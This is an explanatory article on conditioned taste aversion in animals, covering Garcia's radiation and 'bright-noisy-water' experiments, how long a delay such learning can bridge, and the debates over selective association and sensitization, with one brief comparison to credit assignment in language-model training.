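# How animals link illness to food eaten hours earlier, and whether similar priors could guide credit in AI training

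## What is credit assignment, and what is a taste aversion?

In taste aversion learning, an animal that falls ill comes to avoid a taste or flavour it encountered beforehand. In a typical case, a thirsty rat drinks sweetened water, which it has never tasted before. It spends the next few hours in its cage with the usual light and noises, then becomes ill. Two days later, when it has recovered, it encounters the sweet water again and drinks almost none. It shows no new fear of the light or the noises. Lin, Arthurs and Reilly (2016), in *Conditioned taste aversions*, list reports of such learning in slugs, crabs, cod, toads, hawks, bats, monkeys and people, and suspect that most animals with a varied diet are capable of it.

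American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) gives a human example, in which a diner orders an unfamiliar dish at a familiar restaurant and is violently sick that night. The cause might be flu, a familiar food that was badly stored, or a cocktail that reacted with the day's medication. The diner may know all this but will probably still blame the new dish, so strongly that the thought of it becomes nauseating.

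Both cases pose the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier events or actions were responsible for a later outcome. ("Credit" here includes blame.) The problem is hard because many things happen before any outcome and most of them have nothing to do with it. One simple rule is to blame the most recent event, but then the rat would blame whatever it saw or heard in the minutes before the nausea began, and not the drink it had hours earlier. Another is to blame everything equally. If the rat met twenty things that afternoon, each would get a twentieth of the blame, and the rat would become slightly wary of all of them and hardly more wary of the drink than of the light. After enough illnesses the true cause would stand out, since it alone would be present every time, but the animal might die of poisoning before then. Training a language model only on whether its final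 answer is right raises a related problem, because a single score arrives after a long piece of reasoning.

A *cue* is an event, such as a taste, a light or a sound, that may come to predict a later outcome. The older literature calls it the conditioned stimulus. The *outcome* is what follows and matters to the animal. In this field it is usually *malaise*, meaning nausea or gut illness, though many comparison experiments use an electric shock. An *association* is the learned link between the two, seen when the cue alone changes what the animal does. *Contiguity* is closeness in time (or in place) between cue and outcome. A *prior* is a bias about which kinds of event are likely to cause an outcome, present before the evidence of the case at hand. A nervous system that links tastes to nausea more readily than it links sounds to nausea has a prior in this sense, whether or not it calculates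 probabilities.

### The older view of learning

Until the 1960s most learning theorists saw no need for priors of this kind. *From fringe to mainstream*, Gradowski's history of how psychologists received the taste aversion findings, sets out three principles these theorists took for granted: cue and outcome must occur close together, they must do so repeatedly, and any cue an animal can perceive works as well as any other. The first two go back at least to David Hume, who held that associations need contiguity and grow stronger with "constant conjunction". Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at signals for food, stated the third when he wrote that "any natural phenomenon chosen at will" could become a conditioned stimulus. As late as 1956, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, the learning researcher Gregory Kimble wrote that responses could be conditioned "to any stimulus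 that the organism can perceive".

There were decent reasons for believing this. In experiments that paired sights or sounds with food or shock, animals learned little or nothing once the gap grew beyond seconds, according to American Scientist. The view also made research practical. As Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, if the laws of learning are the same everywhere, researchers can discover them in any standard set-up, with rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking keys, and need not study each species and each kind of problem separately. The behaviourists also had a philosophical motive, since they wanted to explain behaviour without appeal to unobservable inner states and distrusted talk of instinct. B. F. Skinner complained that an "instinct of nest-building" only renames the fact that certain birds build nests. Many behaviourists would have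 seen a built-in readiness to blame food for nausea as another such label.

But researchers had tested the principles on only a narrow range of cues and outcomes, mostly tones, lights, puffs of air, food and shocks, and they gave little scrutiny to results that agreed with the principles. John Garcia, the psychologist at the centre of the taste aversion story, described a favourite example in his award address, *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* (1981). In the 1940s Edwin Guthrie and George Horton put cats in a transparent box with an upright pole in the middle. Rubbing against the pole tripped a latch and let the cat out, and the cats rubbed it repeatedly. Guthrie and Horton argued that each cat repeated the last thing it had done before release; others said that immediate release had rewarded the rubbing. Either way, credit went to the act nearest the outcome. More than thirty years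 later, Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard put cats in such a box with no escape and no reward, and the cats still rubbed the pole, much as cats rub against the shins of people coming home. Garcia concluded that nobody had asked for a control group because everybody expected the original result.

### How experimenters produce and measure an aversion

In the wild, an animal takes in the flavour and the poison in the same mouthful. Lin and colleagues point out that experimenters separate the two so that they can vary one and hold the other fixed. They give the animal a harmless drink and make it ill by other means at a time they choose, most often by injecting the salt lithium chloride.

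A 2025 mouse study, *Virally mediated expression of a biologically active peptide*, describes a protocol typical of current practice. The experimenters first restricted the animals' water and spent five days getting them used to drinking from pipettes in short sessions. Thirsty animals drink promptly, so the experimenters know when they tasted the flavour. On day 6 the mice drank saccharin solution from the pipettes for 20 minutes. Forty minutes later, the experimenters injected each mouse with lithium chloride. The mice recovered on days 7 and 8 with only plain water, so that lingering sickness would not be mistaken for a learned aversion. From day 9 they could choose between saccharin and water for 20 minutes a day. A comparison group usually goes through the same routine without the illness. In another mouse study, *Licking microstructure behavior classifies a spectrum of emotional states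 in mice*, the control animals drank the same saccharin and then received an injection of harmless saline.

The measure is simply how much the animal drinks. When there is a choice of two fluids, the mouse study turns the amounts into an aversion index:

aversion index = 100 × water drunk ÷ (water drunk + saccharin drunk)

A mouse with no preference scores 50, and one that drinks 2 ml of water and 0.5 ml of saccharin scores 80. Other laboratories report the same information as a preference score, which is the amount of flavoured drink divided by the total amount drunk. The second mouse's preference score would be 0.2.

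The number of bottles offered at the test can affect whether an aversion is detected. In a one-bottle test, the animal gets only the flavour that preceded its illness and must either drink it or face "going thirsty", as Rabin and Hunt (1986) put it in *Mechanisms of Radiation-Induced Conditioned Taste Aversion Learning*. In a two-bottle test, it can drink water or another neutral fluid instead. A weak aversion may show up only in the two-bottle test, because thirst can override it when there is nothing else to drink.

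One-bottle results can also mislead in the opposite direction. Grote and Brown (1971), in *Conditioned taste aversions*, gave rats saccharin followed by cyclophosphamide, a drug that makes them ill, and on alternate days gave them salt water with no drug. When tested with one fluid at a time, the adult rats on the highest dose drank about a third as much saccharin as the controls did, but their intake of salt water had fallen just as far. Saccharin made up about half of what they drank, as it did for the controls, so what looks like a strong aversion to saccharin may only be a general drop in drinking caused by the drug. The aversion was visible when the rats could choose between the two fluids, with saccharin making up 74% of the controls' intake and 39% of the high-dose rats'. The groups were tiny (only two adult rats survived in the high-dose group), though the younger rats showed the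 same pattern more strongly in the two-bottle test.

A one-bottle test is better, however, for comparing two strong aversions. Batsell and Best (1993), in *One bottle too many?*, made rats ill after they drank a bitter solution, either alone or mixed with saccharin. They expected the mixture to leave a weaker aversion to the bitter taste, since the saccharin would compete with it. Five days later, with a single bottle, rats trained on the bitter taste alone drank 2.7 ml of it on the first test day and rats trained on the mixture drank 6.3 ml. When water was also available, both groups drank about half a millilitre of the bitter solution and the difference disappeared. It returned when Batsell and Best later took the water bottle away from these same animals, so the second bottle had only masked it. They recommend using two bottles to find out whether an aversion exists and one bottle to find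 out which of two aversions is stronger.

Garcia dismissed the standard criticism of one-bottle tests. He argued that a rat has only one tongue, so it compares two drinks by tasting them in turn, no matter how many bottles are on the cage. That is true, but it does not answer Grote and Brown's point about thirst and sickness.

Neither test shows whether the animal finds the taste unpleasant or merely avoids it, so researchers watch its face to find out. Schier, Hyde and Spector (2019), in *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*, describe how rats gape at a taste that has preceded lithium sickness. This reflex is thought to indicate disgust. Earlier work had found that rats avoid a food linked to lactose indigestion without gaping at it.

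### The plastic bottles

People trying to kill rats knew about the effect before psychologists studied it. During the Second World War, a British group led by the ecologist Charles Elton found that rodents often ate only a little poisoned bait, became sick, recovered and then refused the bait. Julian Rzóska, a member of the group, concluded that the animals had learned that the food made them ill.

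In 1951 Garcia left graduate school at Berkeley for the US Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory in San Francisco, where he studied what radiation does to rats. Low doses seemed to do very little, except that the rats appeared to drink less. According to Domjan, this happened only in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles. In their home cages the rats drank normally from glass. Garcia and his colleagues guessed that plastic gave the water a faint taste and that the rats had come to connect this taste with radiation sickness. If so, a stronger taste should produce a stronger effect, so they put saccharin in the water.

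The result was Garcia, Kimeldorf and Koelling (1955), *Conditioned aversion to saccharin resulting from exposure to gamma radiation*, published in *Science*. Of six groups of rats, half drank saccharin solution during the radiation sessions and half drank plain water, and the dose varied between groups. Every rat was later given a choice between sweetened and plain water. Those that had drunk saccharin during the sessions avoided it, more so at higher doses, and according to American Scientist the aversion lasted for over a month after a single pairing. The rats seldom avoided the compartment where they had been exposed. In a 2005 recollection in *Conditioned Taste Aversions*, Garcia called the taste aversion the most sensitive effect of ionizing radiation that he and his colleagues had found.

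The paper did not discuss a second result in its data. The rats that had drunk plain water during exposure moved away from water and towards saccharin, even though water was their most familiar drink. Garcia wanted to point this out, but Kimeldorf talked him out of it, arguing that reviewers would have enough trouble accepting a saccharin aversion at such low doses.

The 1955 experiment clearly went against the principle of repetition, since one pairing was enough, but it is less clear whether it also went against contiguity. Gradowski says it did, but the rats drank the saccharin during the exposure, as SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* records, so only the sickness could have come late. In 1957, Garcia and Kimeldorf still described their results as "consistent with accepted concepts of conditioning". Garcia's group challenged contiguity directly in 1966 by giving rats a sweet drink and delaying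 the injection that made them sick.

### Rejection and acceptance

Several journals, including *Science*, rejected that paper and a companion from the same year on which cues rats connect with illness and which with shock. Both finally appeared in *Psychonomic Science*, a minor journal that did not send papers out to referees. Garcia recalled that some reviewers of the companion paper said it used too many treatments, while others said it used too few. One objected that nobody knew how X-rays produced their effect, and Garcia remarked that the same was true of shock. He called the editors "neophobic", the term for an animal's wariness of unfamiliar food, and claimed that they got used to a new finding after one exposure. Twice, a journal that had rejected one of his papers promptly accepted a follow-up that made the same point.

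This is one man's account, told humorously and with some bitterness, but the correspondence that Gradowski draws on supports much of it. William Estes, who edited the leading American journal for such work, rejected the delay paper because a reviewer criticized its method and its lack of "general theoretical relevance". When Garcia protested, Estes replied that the reviewer was familiar with the relevant Polish and Russian studies, "although I'm not sure you are". Another researcher, who had studied delayed reward for years, said publicly that the findings were about as likely as bird droppings in a cuckoo clock.

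The critics had a point about control groups. Illness might make a rat wary of any odd taste for a while, whether or not it had tasted anything before falling ill. To rule this out, an experiment needs animals that get the illness without the pairing. The 1955 study had plain-water groups, but the 1966 companion paper had no such controls. Domjan, who sided with Garcia at the time, later came to think the objection was fair. He and Van Miller ran the missing controls and still found the effect, publishing their results in 1981.

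By then most of the field had accepted Garcia's findings. Younger psychologists, including Paul Rozin and Martin Seligman, had confirmed them within about five years of the 1966 papers. The American Psychological Association gave Garcia its Distinguished Scientific Contribution Award in 1979, and he entered the National Academy of Sciences in 1983. According to Rozin, Estes eventually called rejecting the 1966 papers his biggest mistake as an editor.

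## How long a delay can taste aversion learning bridge?

In the 1966 delay experiment, Garcia, Ervin and Koelling let groups of eight rats drink saccharin and then, after different delays, injected them with apomorphine, a drug that causes nausea. Garcia later wrote that delays of up to 30 minutes had little effect on the strength of the aversion, and according to American Scientist some of the early delays reached 75 minutes. In 1967 his group repeated the experiment with a benefit instead of illness. Rats short of the vitamin thiamine drank saccharin and later received a thiamine injection. They drank more saccharin afterwards, and a 30-minute delay again made little difference, so rats can link a taste to a delayed benefit as well as a delayed harm.

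James Smith and David Roll stretched the interval much further in the same year. Spector (2019) describes the design in *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*. Thirsty rats got used to drinking their daily water in 20 minutes. One day Smith and Roll gave them 0.1% saccharin instead, then exposed them to X-rays for 3.3 minutes after a delay of 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours. A day later the rats had 48 hours to choose between saccharin and water, and the experimenters swapped the bottles halfway through in case a rat favoured one side. Control rats went through the same routine without the X-rays. The irradiated rats avoided saccharin even after the 12-hour delay, though at that delay the difference from the controls was only marginally significant. With 4% sucrose, the longest delay that still produced a significant aversion was 6 hours.

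The aversion weakened at the longer delays, which a sick rat's general wariness of odd tastes would not explain. Every irradiated group had the same dose and took the test at the same time after it, so general wariness should have reduced their saccharin drinking equally. Comparison with the controls could not rule out such wariness, because the controls received no X-rays. Researchers call the curve that shows the aversion weakening with delay a *delay gradient*, and they disagree about whether it reflects fading memory, interference from other tastes or a growing sense that the food was safe. Garcia also mentions an experiment in which rats sick from lithium were wary of a new sweet taste 35 minutes after the injection but not 6 hours after it.

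Green and Rachlin (1976), in *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, produced taste aversions without drugs or radiation. They gave rats saccharin and later spun them on a turntable, and the rats learned to avoid saccharin even when the spinning came up to 9 hours later. The effect depended on the number of rotations, so a short, fast ride worked as well as a long, slow one.

The longest reported delay is 24 hours, in a 1973 rat study by Etscorn and Stephens. Other work from that year suggests that this result is not typical. Andrews (1973), in *The Combined Effects of Dosage Level and CS-UCS Interval*, gave 160 rats saccharin and later put salt water into their stomachs through a tube, using four concentrations (one of them harmless) and five delays. The rats formed aversions at 0.5, 1.5 and 4.5 hours, but none at 13.5 or 24 hours, however strong the salt. Kalat and Rozin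 (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, used rats poisoned after 24 hours as the baseline for judging aversions at shorter delays. Some laboratories still use a 24-hour gap as their control condition because they expect no aversion to form. The usual limit in adult rats seems to be between one and twelve hours, depending on the experiment. Newborn rats fail at the longer delays.

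| Experiment | Taste | Cause of illness | Longest delay with an aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Roll, described by Spector | Saccharin | X-rays | 12 hours (marginal) |
| Smith and Roll, described by Spector | Sucrose | X-rays | 6 hours |
| Green and Rachlin | Saccharin | Rotation | 9 hours |
| Andrews | Saccharin | Strong salt water | 4.5 hours (none at 13.5) |
| Kalat and Rozin | Sucrose | Lithium chloride | 4 hours (none at 6) |

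### What moves the limit

The maximum delay depends partly on the taste. Smith and Roll's rats learned to avoid saccharin at longer delays than sucrose, and nobody knows why. Spector suspects that saccharin is slightly bitter at 0.1%, which would make it more noticeable. Smell at first seemed to work only over much shorter delays. Garcia describes an experiment by his colleague Claire Palmerino in which rats learned to avoid an odour if illness came at once but not if it came 30 minutes later. When the odour accompanied a taste, however, rats later avoided the odour on its own even if illness had come two hours after it. In later experiments, stronger odours were as effective as tastes at a delay of four hours, so part of the original difference may have come from comparing a faint smell with a strong taste.

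A larger dose can make up for a longer delay. In *Long-delay learning in intraoral conditioned taste aversion*, experimenters infused 5% sucrose directly into rats' mouths and then injected lithium chloride. At 19 mg per kilogram of body weight, the rats formed a lasting aversion only if the injection came immediately. They needed 38 mg to learn across a 10-minute delay and 76 mg to learn across an hour. Even the highest dose produced no aversion at delays of 3 hours or more. In Andrews's experiment, a stronger dose of salt made aversions stronger and slower to fade, but it produced none at the delays tested beyond 4.5 hours. Andrews tested no delays between 4.5 and 13.5 hours, though, so a stronger dose could have extended the limit by a few hours undetected.

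The number of bottles at the test matters too. Kalat and Rozin encountered the masking that Batsell and Best later described, both with sucrose and with casein hydrolysate, a solution of broken-down milk protein. When water was also available, rats poisoned after half an hour and rats poisoned after 4 hours both drank less than 1 ml of the test solution, so the test didn't show whether the longer delay had weakened learning. When Kalat and Rozin offered the solution alone the next day, the rats poisoned after 4 hours showed a weaker aversion on average, though the difference was clearer for some solutions than others. Smith and Roll wanted to detect even a very weak aversion, and two days of free choice suited that well. The infusion experiment offered no alternative drink, which may be one reason it found such a short maximum delay.

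It is unclear whether learning weakens when the delay is very short. In the infusion experiment, learning was best with a 10-minute gap and slightly worse with no gap, but the differences between 0 and 60 minutes were not statistically significant. The lowest dose also worked only with no gap, which suggests that a shorter delay helps. If learning does weaken with no gap, the most likely reason is that natural poisons take time to act, so a learning mechanism suited to digestion may work poorly when taste and sickness start together.

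The meaning of a zero gap is also unclear, because the experimenter controls when the injection or the X-rays begin, but the nausea starts later and may last for hours. Andrews describes a 1964 study by McLaurin in which rats formed an aversion to a taste they met only after irradiation. The rats were probably still sick when they drank, which would explain the aversion without any learning backwards in time.

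The evidence on people is more limited. EBSCO's *Taste aversion* recounts the well-known case of the psychologist Martin Seligman, who ate steak with béarnaise sauce and became violently ill with stomach flu six hours later. He could not bear the sauce afterwards, but he still liked the steak and formed no dislike of the plates or of the opera he had attended in between. Six hours is well within the range found in rats. But this is one man's recollection, and as a learning theorist he knew what to look for. The flu must also have been developing before he became violently ill, so he may have first felt faint nausea less than six hours after eating the sauce.

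### Could an aftertaste close the gap?

Some saccharin may linger on the tongue or in the blood, so that the rat is still tasting it when the nausea arrives. The rat could then learn by ordinary contiguity, and its aversion to the aftertaste would spread to the original drink. Kwok and Boakes (2015), in *Taste Aversion Learning Despite Long Delays*, cite the psychologist M. E. Bitterman as one proponent of this explanation, in 1975.

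Andrews had already collected several replies. After six hours a rat has digested its sucrose, and all that could remain is a slight rise in blood sugar, which it could hardly taste. The rat also can't bring the drink back up and taste it again, because rats cannot vomit. Rats have also formed aversions to small amounts of dilute hydrochloric acid, which would scarcely change the acidity of a stomach already full of the same acid. These are good arguments for sucrose and acid, but the first is weaker for saccharin, because the body does not break it down. Most of the long-delay experiments used saccharin.

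Marvin Nachman ran a better test in 1970, using the temperature of a drink as the cue. Rats learned to avoid drinks of a particular temperature even when the sickness came after a delay. A drink reaches body temperature soon after a rat swallows it, so no trace of the original temperature could have remained when the nausea began. Kwok and Boakes consider this the most compelling evidence against the aftertaste account. Rozin gave rats two concentrations of one substance and made them ill after only one of them, which they learned to avoid. An aftertaste could not reliably tell the two apart, because the residue of a strong solution becomes as weak as the dilute one while it fades. Kalat and Rozin conclude that aftertastes may sometimes help but that rats do not need them.

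Two other explanations for how rats bridge the gap also fail. One was that eating produces immediate bodily sensations, which become unpleasant after repeated poisonings and so punish the eating at once. That requires several pairings, but rats can learn across a delay of hours from just one. The other was that illness might merely interrupt the process by which rats overcome their caution about a new food and consume more of it. Kwok and Boakes point out that this could only work for tastes that rats initially distrust, and rats readily drink the usual saccharin and sucrose solutions from the start.

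### Delays in other kinds of learning

For most other learning, Kwok and Boakes put the limit at about a minute. Perin's *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient* cites two early studies in which delaying food did not harm learning, one with a 30-second wait and the other with a five-minute wait. But in both, the animals waited in the feeding compartment with the food in front of them under a perforated lid, so the place and the food could have acted as an immediate reward. In two studies that kept the animals outside the compartment, a one-minute wait slowed learning badly.

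Perin then measured how quickly animals responded when food came 0, 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds after the response. After 50 trials, even animals with a 2-second delay were slower than those fed immediately. In two experiments from the 1950s that Andrews mentions, rats kept pressing a lever for food that came five or ten seconds later, but how well they did depended on whether they stayed facing the lever, so they may have bridged the delay by holding that posture.

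The strongest challenge came from Bow Tong Lett, who reported in 1973 and 1975 that rats could learn which way to turn in a T-shaped maze when the reward came up to an hour later. *Long delay learning in the T-maze* (Lett, 1977) describes how Lett moved each rat to its home cage as soon as it had chosen a side. After the delay, Lett returned the rat to the start of the maze, where it found a reward only if its choice had been correct. Kwok and Boakes describe a version with a 24-hour delay. A thesis from Lett's university, *Place of delay and interference in long delay learning*, reports that with a one-minute delay, rats learned the correct side if they waited in their home cages but not if they waited in the start box.

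William Roberts published a failure to replicate learning with a one-minute delay in 1976, and Kwok and Boakes note that other researchers have long questioned how reliable Lett's data are. Even if the results hold, the rats may not have linked two events an hour apart. Returning to the maze could have reminded them of their last choice, so that they remembered it when they got the reward. Lett acknowledged that the data could not rule this out. In the 1977 experiments, the rats received their reward in the home cage instead, which should have removed the reminder. They still improved with delays of up to two minutes, although this took weeks at one trial a day. Seeing the experimenter bring the reward might also have reminded them of their choice.

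Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas offered another explanation in 1979. *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons* (Edgar, 1984) describes their work in detail. They noticed that rats learned a maze well despite a 60-second delay if someone picked them up immediately after they chose. They proposed that a striking event makes the animal search its memory for what it has just done, which "marks" that act and makes it easier to recall when food arrives. In a later experiment with a two-minute delay, a two-second light or burst of noise after each choice worked even better than handling, while rats with no marker failed to learn. The marker followed both right and wrong choices, so it could not have worked by rewarding the right ones. Nor did it merely excite the animals, because learning was much slower when it came 30 seconds after the choice. Lett had also picked the rats up as soon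 as they chose, so marking may explain some of those results. Edgar found no sign of the effect in eight experiments with pigeons, then produced it with a different procedure.

Marking weakens any claim that only taste can survive a delay, and a rat can also learn from one shock to stay out of a place. Taste aversion learning is unusual because it combines a long delay with a single trial. Lieberman's rats needed repeated trials and a signal straight after the choice to learn across two minutes, whereas a rat that drinks saccharin gets no such signal and can learn from one illness several hours later. Carter (2025) still singles out taste aversion learning for this ability. The difference may be one of degree, as critics of Garcia have argued about several features he thought unique, but six hours is 360 times as long as the one minute at which most other learning fails.

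## Why is the taste blamed and not the sights and sounds?

Garcia's delay experiment tested only taste, so it could not answer this question. To answer it, Garcia and Koelling gave rats a taste, a light and a sound together in a companion paper from the same year, *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966). They followed the cues with illness or electric shock, then tested which ones the rats avoided.

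A rat has to drink to taste something, whereas a light or a noise reaches it whatever it does, so it might learn more about the taste simply because its own behaviour produced it. To make the comparison fair, Garcia and Koelling set up the drinking spout so that licking it produced a flash of light and a click as well as flavoured water. The study became known as the "bright-noisy-water" experiment. They gave each of four groups of ten rats a different treatment: X-rays, lithium chloride, immediate shock or delayed shock. After several training sessions, they tested the flavour separately from the light and click.

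The rats that had received X-rays or lithium avoided the flavoured water but not the bright, noisy water, while the shocked rats did the reverse. What a rat learns must therefore depend on how well the cue and the outcome go together, a pattern researchers call *selective association*. Taste being a stronger cue than light or sound would not alone explain the results, because the shocked rats should then have avoided the taste too. Nor would illness being a more powerful outcome than shock, because the sick rats should then have avoided both kinds of cue more than the shocked rats did.

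Domjan points out that the experiment is just as much evidence about fear, although people usually cite it to show that there is something special about taste and illness. The shocked rats blamed the light and the clicks rather than the taste, even though they could easily notice the taste.

The experiment did not use long delays between drinking and illness, so Garcia's two 1966 papers established the selectivity and the learning over long delays separately.

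In 1968 Garcia's group repeated the comparison with food. Hungry rats ate pellets that differed in size or flavour, and they learned to avoid a size when shock followed and a flavour when illness followed. Domjan considers this version less well controlled, because the rats encountered a pellet's size more passively than its taste. That difference probably didn't matter. In 1972 Domjan and Wilson delivered fluid straight into rats' mouths through an implanted tube, so the rats did nothing to produce either cue. Some rats received saccharin and others received water while a tone played, and illness still affected the response to the taste more than to the tone.

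### Would a rat blame a sound if it had no taste to blame?

In the 1966 experiment, the taste, light and clicks always came together during training. Larsen and Hyde (1977), in *A comparison of learned aversions to gustatory and exteroceptive cues in rats*, objected that an experimenter who combines cues cannot control which of them the animal will use. Animals often learn less about one cue when another is present, which is called *overshadowing*. Overshadowing alone does not explain the results, because taste would have to overshadow light before illness and light would have to overshadow taste before shock, which is itself selective association. But because overshadowing was possible, the experiment leaves open whether a sick rat would have blamed the clicks if the taste had been uninformative.

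Larsen and Hyde arranged for only one cue to predict illness for each rat. Their 24 rats had a ten-minute drinking session every day for 20 days, and on a random half of those days they received an injection of apomorphine, which made them ill. For half the rats, the cue was taste. They got one flavour (salty or sweet) on sick days and the other on safe days, while a clicker sounded every day whenever they touched the spout. For the other rats, the clicker sounded only on sick days and the flavour never changed. Within each half, some rats received the injection two minutes into the session and others 45 minutes after it ended.

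When taste predicted illness, the rats soon drank less of the flavour that came before it, even when the injection came 45 minutes later. When the clicker was the predictor instead, they drank as much on sick days as on safe days until the end of the experiment. Larsen and Hyde saw "not even the slightest hint" of learning about the sound after ten illnesses, though they allowed that the rats might have learned eventually. Each group had only six rats, so the experiment could have missed a weak effect.

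Perhaps the rats did connect the sound with illness but could not recall the connection when tested. Schachtman, Kasprow and Miller (1984), in *Reminder treatments do not alleviate cue-to-consequence deficits*, took this possibility seriously because several other apparent failures of learning had turned out to be failures of recall. In overshadowing, for instance, briefly presenting the cue or the outcome alone could reveal an association that an earlier test had missed.

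In the first experiment, a tone started 30 seconds before a lithium injection and continued for 30 minutes afterwards, while the rats were visibly sick. Other rats had sugar water instead of the tone. Four days later, rats from the sugar group typically took about ten minutes to complete 250 licks of sugar water. Rats from the tone group took less than a minute to complete 250 licks with the tone playing, which was not reliably different from rats that had received the tone and the lithium two hours apart. Reminding the rats with another tone or another dose of lithium made no difference. Five further experiments with altered tones, timings and reminders also found no evidence that rats linked the tone to the illness. In the same laboratory, a single pairing of this tone with a fairly weak shock had repeatedly made rats afraid of it, so the rats could hear the tone and learn about it.

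Schachtman and colleagues concluded that the association between tone and illness had never formed, but they do not claim that it never can. Researchers widely accept that repeated pairings produce some learning about sights and sounds that precede illness, and indirect tests have detected such learning even in rats that showed no open avoidance. In one kind of test, what a rat has already learned about a light or sound reduces what it then learns about a taste. The bias therefore seems to make some associations weak and slow to form without ruling them out.

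### Is it a matter of timing?

A shock starts and stops abruptly, while nausea builds up and may last for hours. The rats might have been matching time courses, linking tastes to slow outcomes and sounds to sudden ones, which would not require a bias towards taste as a cause of illness. Garcia replied that researchers had given shocks to different parts of the body and varied their intensity over time to imitate illness, and that the selective effect had not changed.

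However, Krane and Wagner found in 1975 that rats learned to avoid saccharin when the shock was delayed, whereas lights and tones worked better when the shock came quickly. A taste lingers in the mouth, so a rat shocked immediately may still taste the saccharin after the shock ends, which would make the taste a poor signal of when to expect a shock. Whatever the reason, the result shows that rats can connect taste with shock, and that an experiment using only immediate shock may underestimate how well they do so. Domjan accepts that rats can learn this connection but notes that the conditions were very different from those of the selective association experiments.

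Timing is a much weaker explanation for why rats don't blame sounds for illness. In Schachtman and colleagues' experiment, the tone was still playing while the rats were sick, so no delay separated the two. In Larsen and Hyde's immediate condition, the apomorphine caused severe nausea within about a minute, and the rats stopped drinking as soon as they became ill, so they could have heard the clicks almost until the nausea began.

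Rats also seem to learn differently from shock and from illness. According to Garcia, a rat can use a flavour to avoid shock, but the flavour then serves only as a warning. After illness, the rat gapes at the flavour, which suggests that it dislikes the flavour itself.

### Did illness merely make the rats wary of tastes?

Without the missing control groups, which the 1968 pellet experiment also lacked, it was unclear whether the aversions depended on pairing at all. M. E. Bitterman criticized this omission in *Science* in 1975. In the exchange that followed, he argued that illness might have produced the aversion to saccharin, and shock the aversion to a sound, "quite independently of pairing". Learning researchers call this *sensitization* when an outcome temporarily makes an animal more reactive to other events, whether or not those events came before it.

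Garcia answered by pointing to the plain-water groups in his 1955 radiation study, which had not become averse to saccharin. This is a good answer for taste and illness, but that is only one of the four combinations in the bright-noisy-water experiment. It doesn't show whether shock alone makes rats wary of lights and clicks. Domjan and Wilson had included rats that received harmless saline injections, which showed how much rats drink when nothing bad happens to them. But those rats never became ill, so they could not show how illness affects a rat's reaction to tastes in general.

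In 1976 Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland offered a version of the objection that could explain the whole crossover, which was that illness might make a rat more sensitive to tastes and shock might make it more sensitive to sights and sounds. The bright-noisy-water experiment was open to this explanation because it used several training trials. An illness on one trial could have changed how the rats reacted to the taste on the next, producing the same results even if no rat had connected a particular taste with its illness.

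Domjan found this plausible because he had already discovered that recently poisoned rats are unusually wary of new flavours and that the wariness fades as they recover. He and Van Miller, a doctoral student, then tested whether shock makes rats wary of new sounds and lights. They let some rats get used to a spout that produced a noise and others to a spout that produced a light, then shocked the rats and gave them a choice between the two spouts. The rats avoided whichever cue was new to them if the shock came immediately before the test, but a shock five minutes earlier had no effect.

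Miller and Domjan also ran the lithium experiment mentioned earlier, in which illness made rats wary of a new taste for less than six hours. In their final comparison, shock made rats warier of lights and noises but not of tastes, while lithium made them warier of tastes but not of lights and noises. So Rescorla and Holland were right that this kind of sensitization exists. Garcia took the finding as more evidence for his own view, because it showed the same pairings as the learning. That is reasonable as a point about how rats' brains are organized. But the dispute is about whether rats can work out which taste made them ill, and a sick rat that distrusts every new taste hasn't done that.

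The sensitization fades within hours, so it could affect training only if the trials came fairly close together, and using a single trial removes the problem. Researchers already knew that rats could learn a taste aversion in one trial, but by 1981 only three published papers had reported the full crossover, and all of them had used several trials. Miller and Domjan reproduced the crossover with a single training trial.

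The outcome alone could still have changed how the rats reacted at the test. To rule this out, Miller and Domjan followed a suggestion from Rescorla and Holland and gave every rat in the four main groups both shock and lithium, but presented the cue before only one of the two. If shock or illness alone changed a rat's reaction to lights or tastes, it should do so whichever outcome had followed the cue. Two other groups received only saline. On days 3 to 5, all the rats spent time in the apparatus with nothing happening, to remove any fear of the place. On day 6, each rat could drink either from a spout that produced its cue or from one that gave plain water.

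| Cue on day 1 | What followed it | Day 2 | Response to the cue on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Lithium | Shock | No sign of an aversion |
| Light | Shock | Lithium | Almost complete avoidance |
| Light | Saline | Saline | Comparison group |
| Saccharin | Lithium | Shock | Almost complete avoidance |
| Saccharin | Shock | Lithium | No sign of an aversion |
| Saccharin | Saline | Saline | Comparison group |

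Two groups of rats tasted saccharin and received both lithium and a shock, all within two days. The groups differed only in which outcome followed the taste, yet one avoided saccharin and the other did not. The same was true of the two groups that were shown the light. General wariness cannot explain this result, especially since the effects Miller and Domjan measured would have disappeared days before the test.

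All these experiments measured drinking, which might be a better measure of some associations than of others. A rat could fear a light and still drink. In 1984 Miller removed the spout and recorded how long the rats stayed near where it had been. Rats that had been ill kept away if the spout had produced the taste, but not if it had produced the light. Shocked rats did the opposite.

Miller then stopped using the spout, and instead infused saccharin into the rats' mouths and played bursts of noise regardless of what the rats did. After shock, the noise made rats freeze and rear up less often. After illness, the saccharin made them gape, wipe their chins and shake their heads. Neither set of reactions appeared in rats given the other outcome. The selectivity therefore appears to be in what the rats learned, not just in how they showed it.

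Some researchers still had doubts. In a 1988 review, Rescorla wrote that later work, including the 1981 experiments, had put the phenomenon on "sound ground", but he still suggested that it might reflect sensitization. Domjan complains that this overlooks the experiments that had ruled out sensitization. As late as 2006, Bitterman called some of the field's procedures "terribly crude" and said they gave no meaningful control over the cue, the outcome or the interval between them. Domjan found this odd because Bitterman had spent years studying bees that flew freely to a feeding station, where the experimenter also has little control over these things.

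Researchers have published about three thousand reports of taste aversions, but Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen papers test the full crossover. Two are by Garcia and his colleagues, and five are by Domjan and his. Domjan thinks there are so few because the comparison makes little sense to anyone who starts from an animal's natural life, where avoiding poison and avoiding predators are separate problems. The psychologists who put shock and illness into the same experiment did so to test a general theory of learning.

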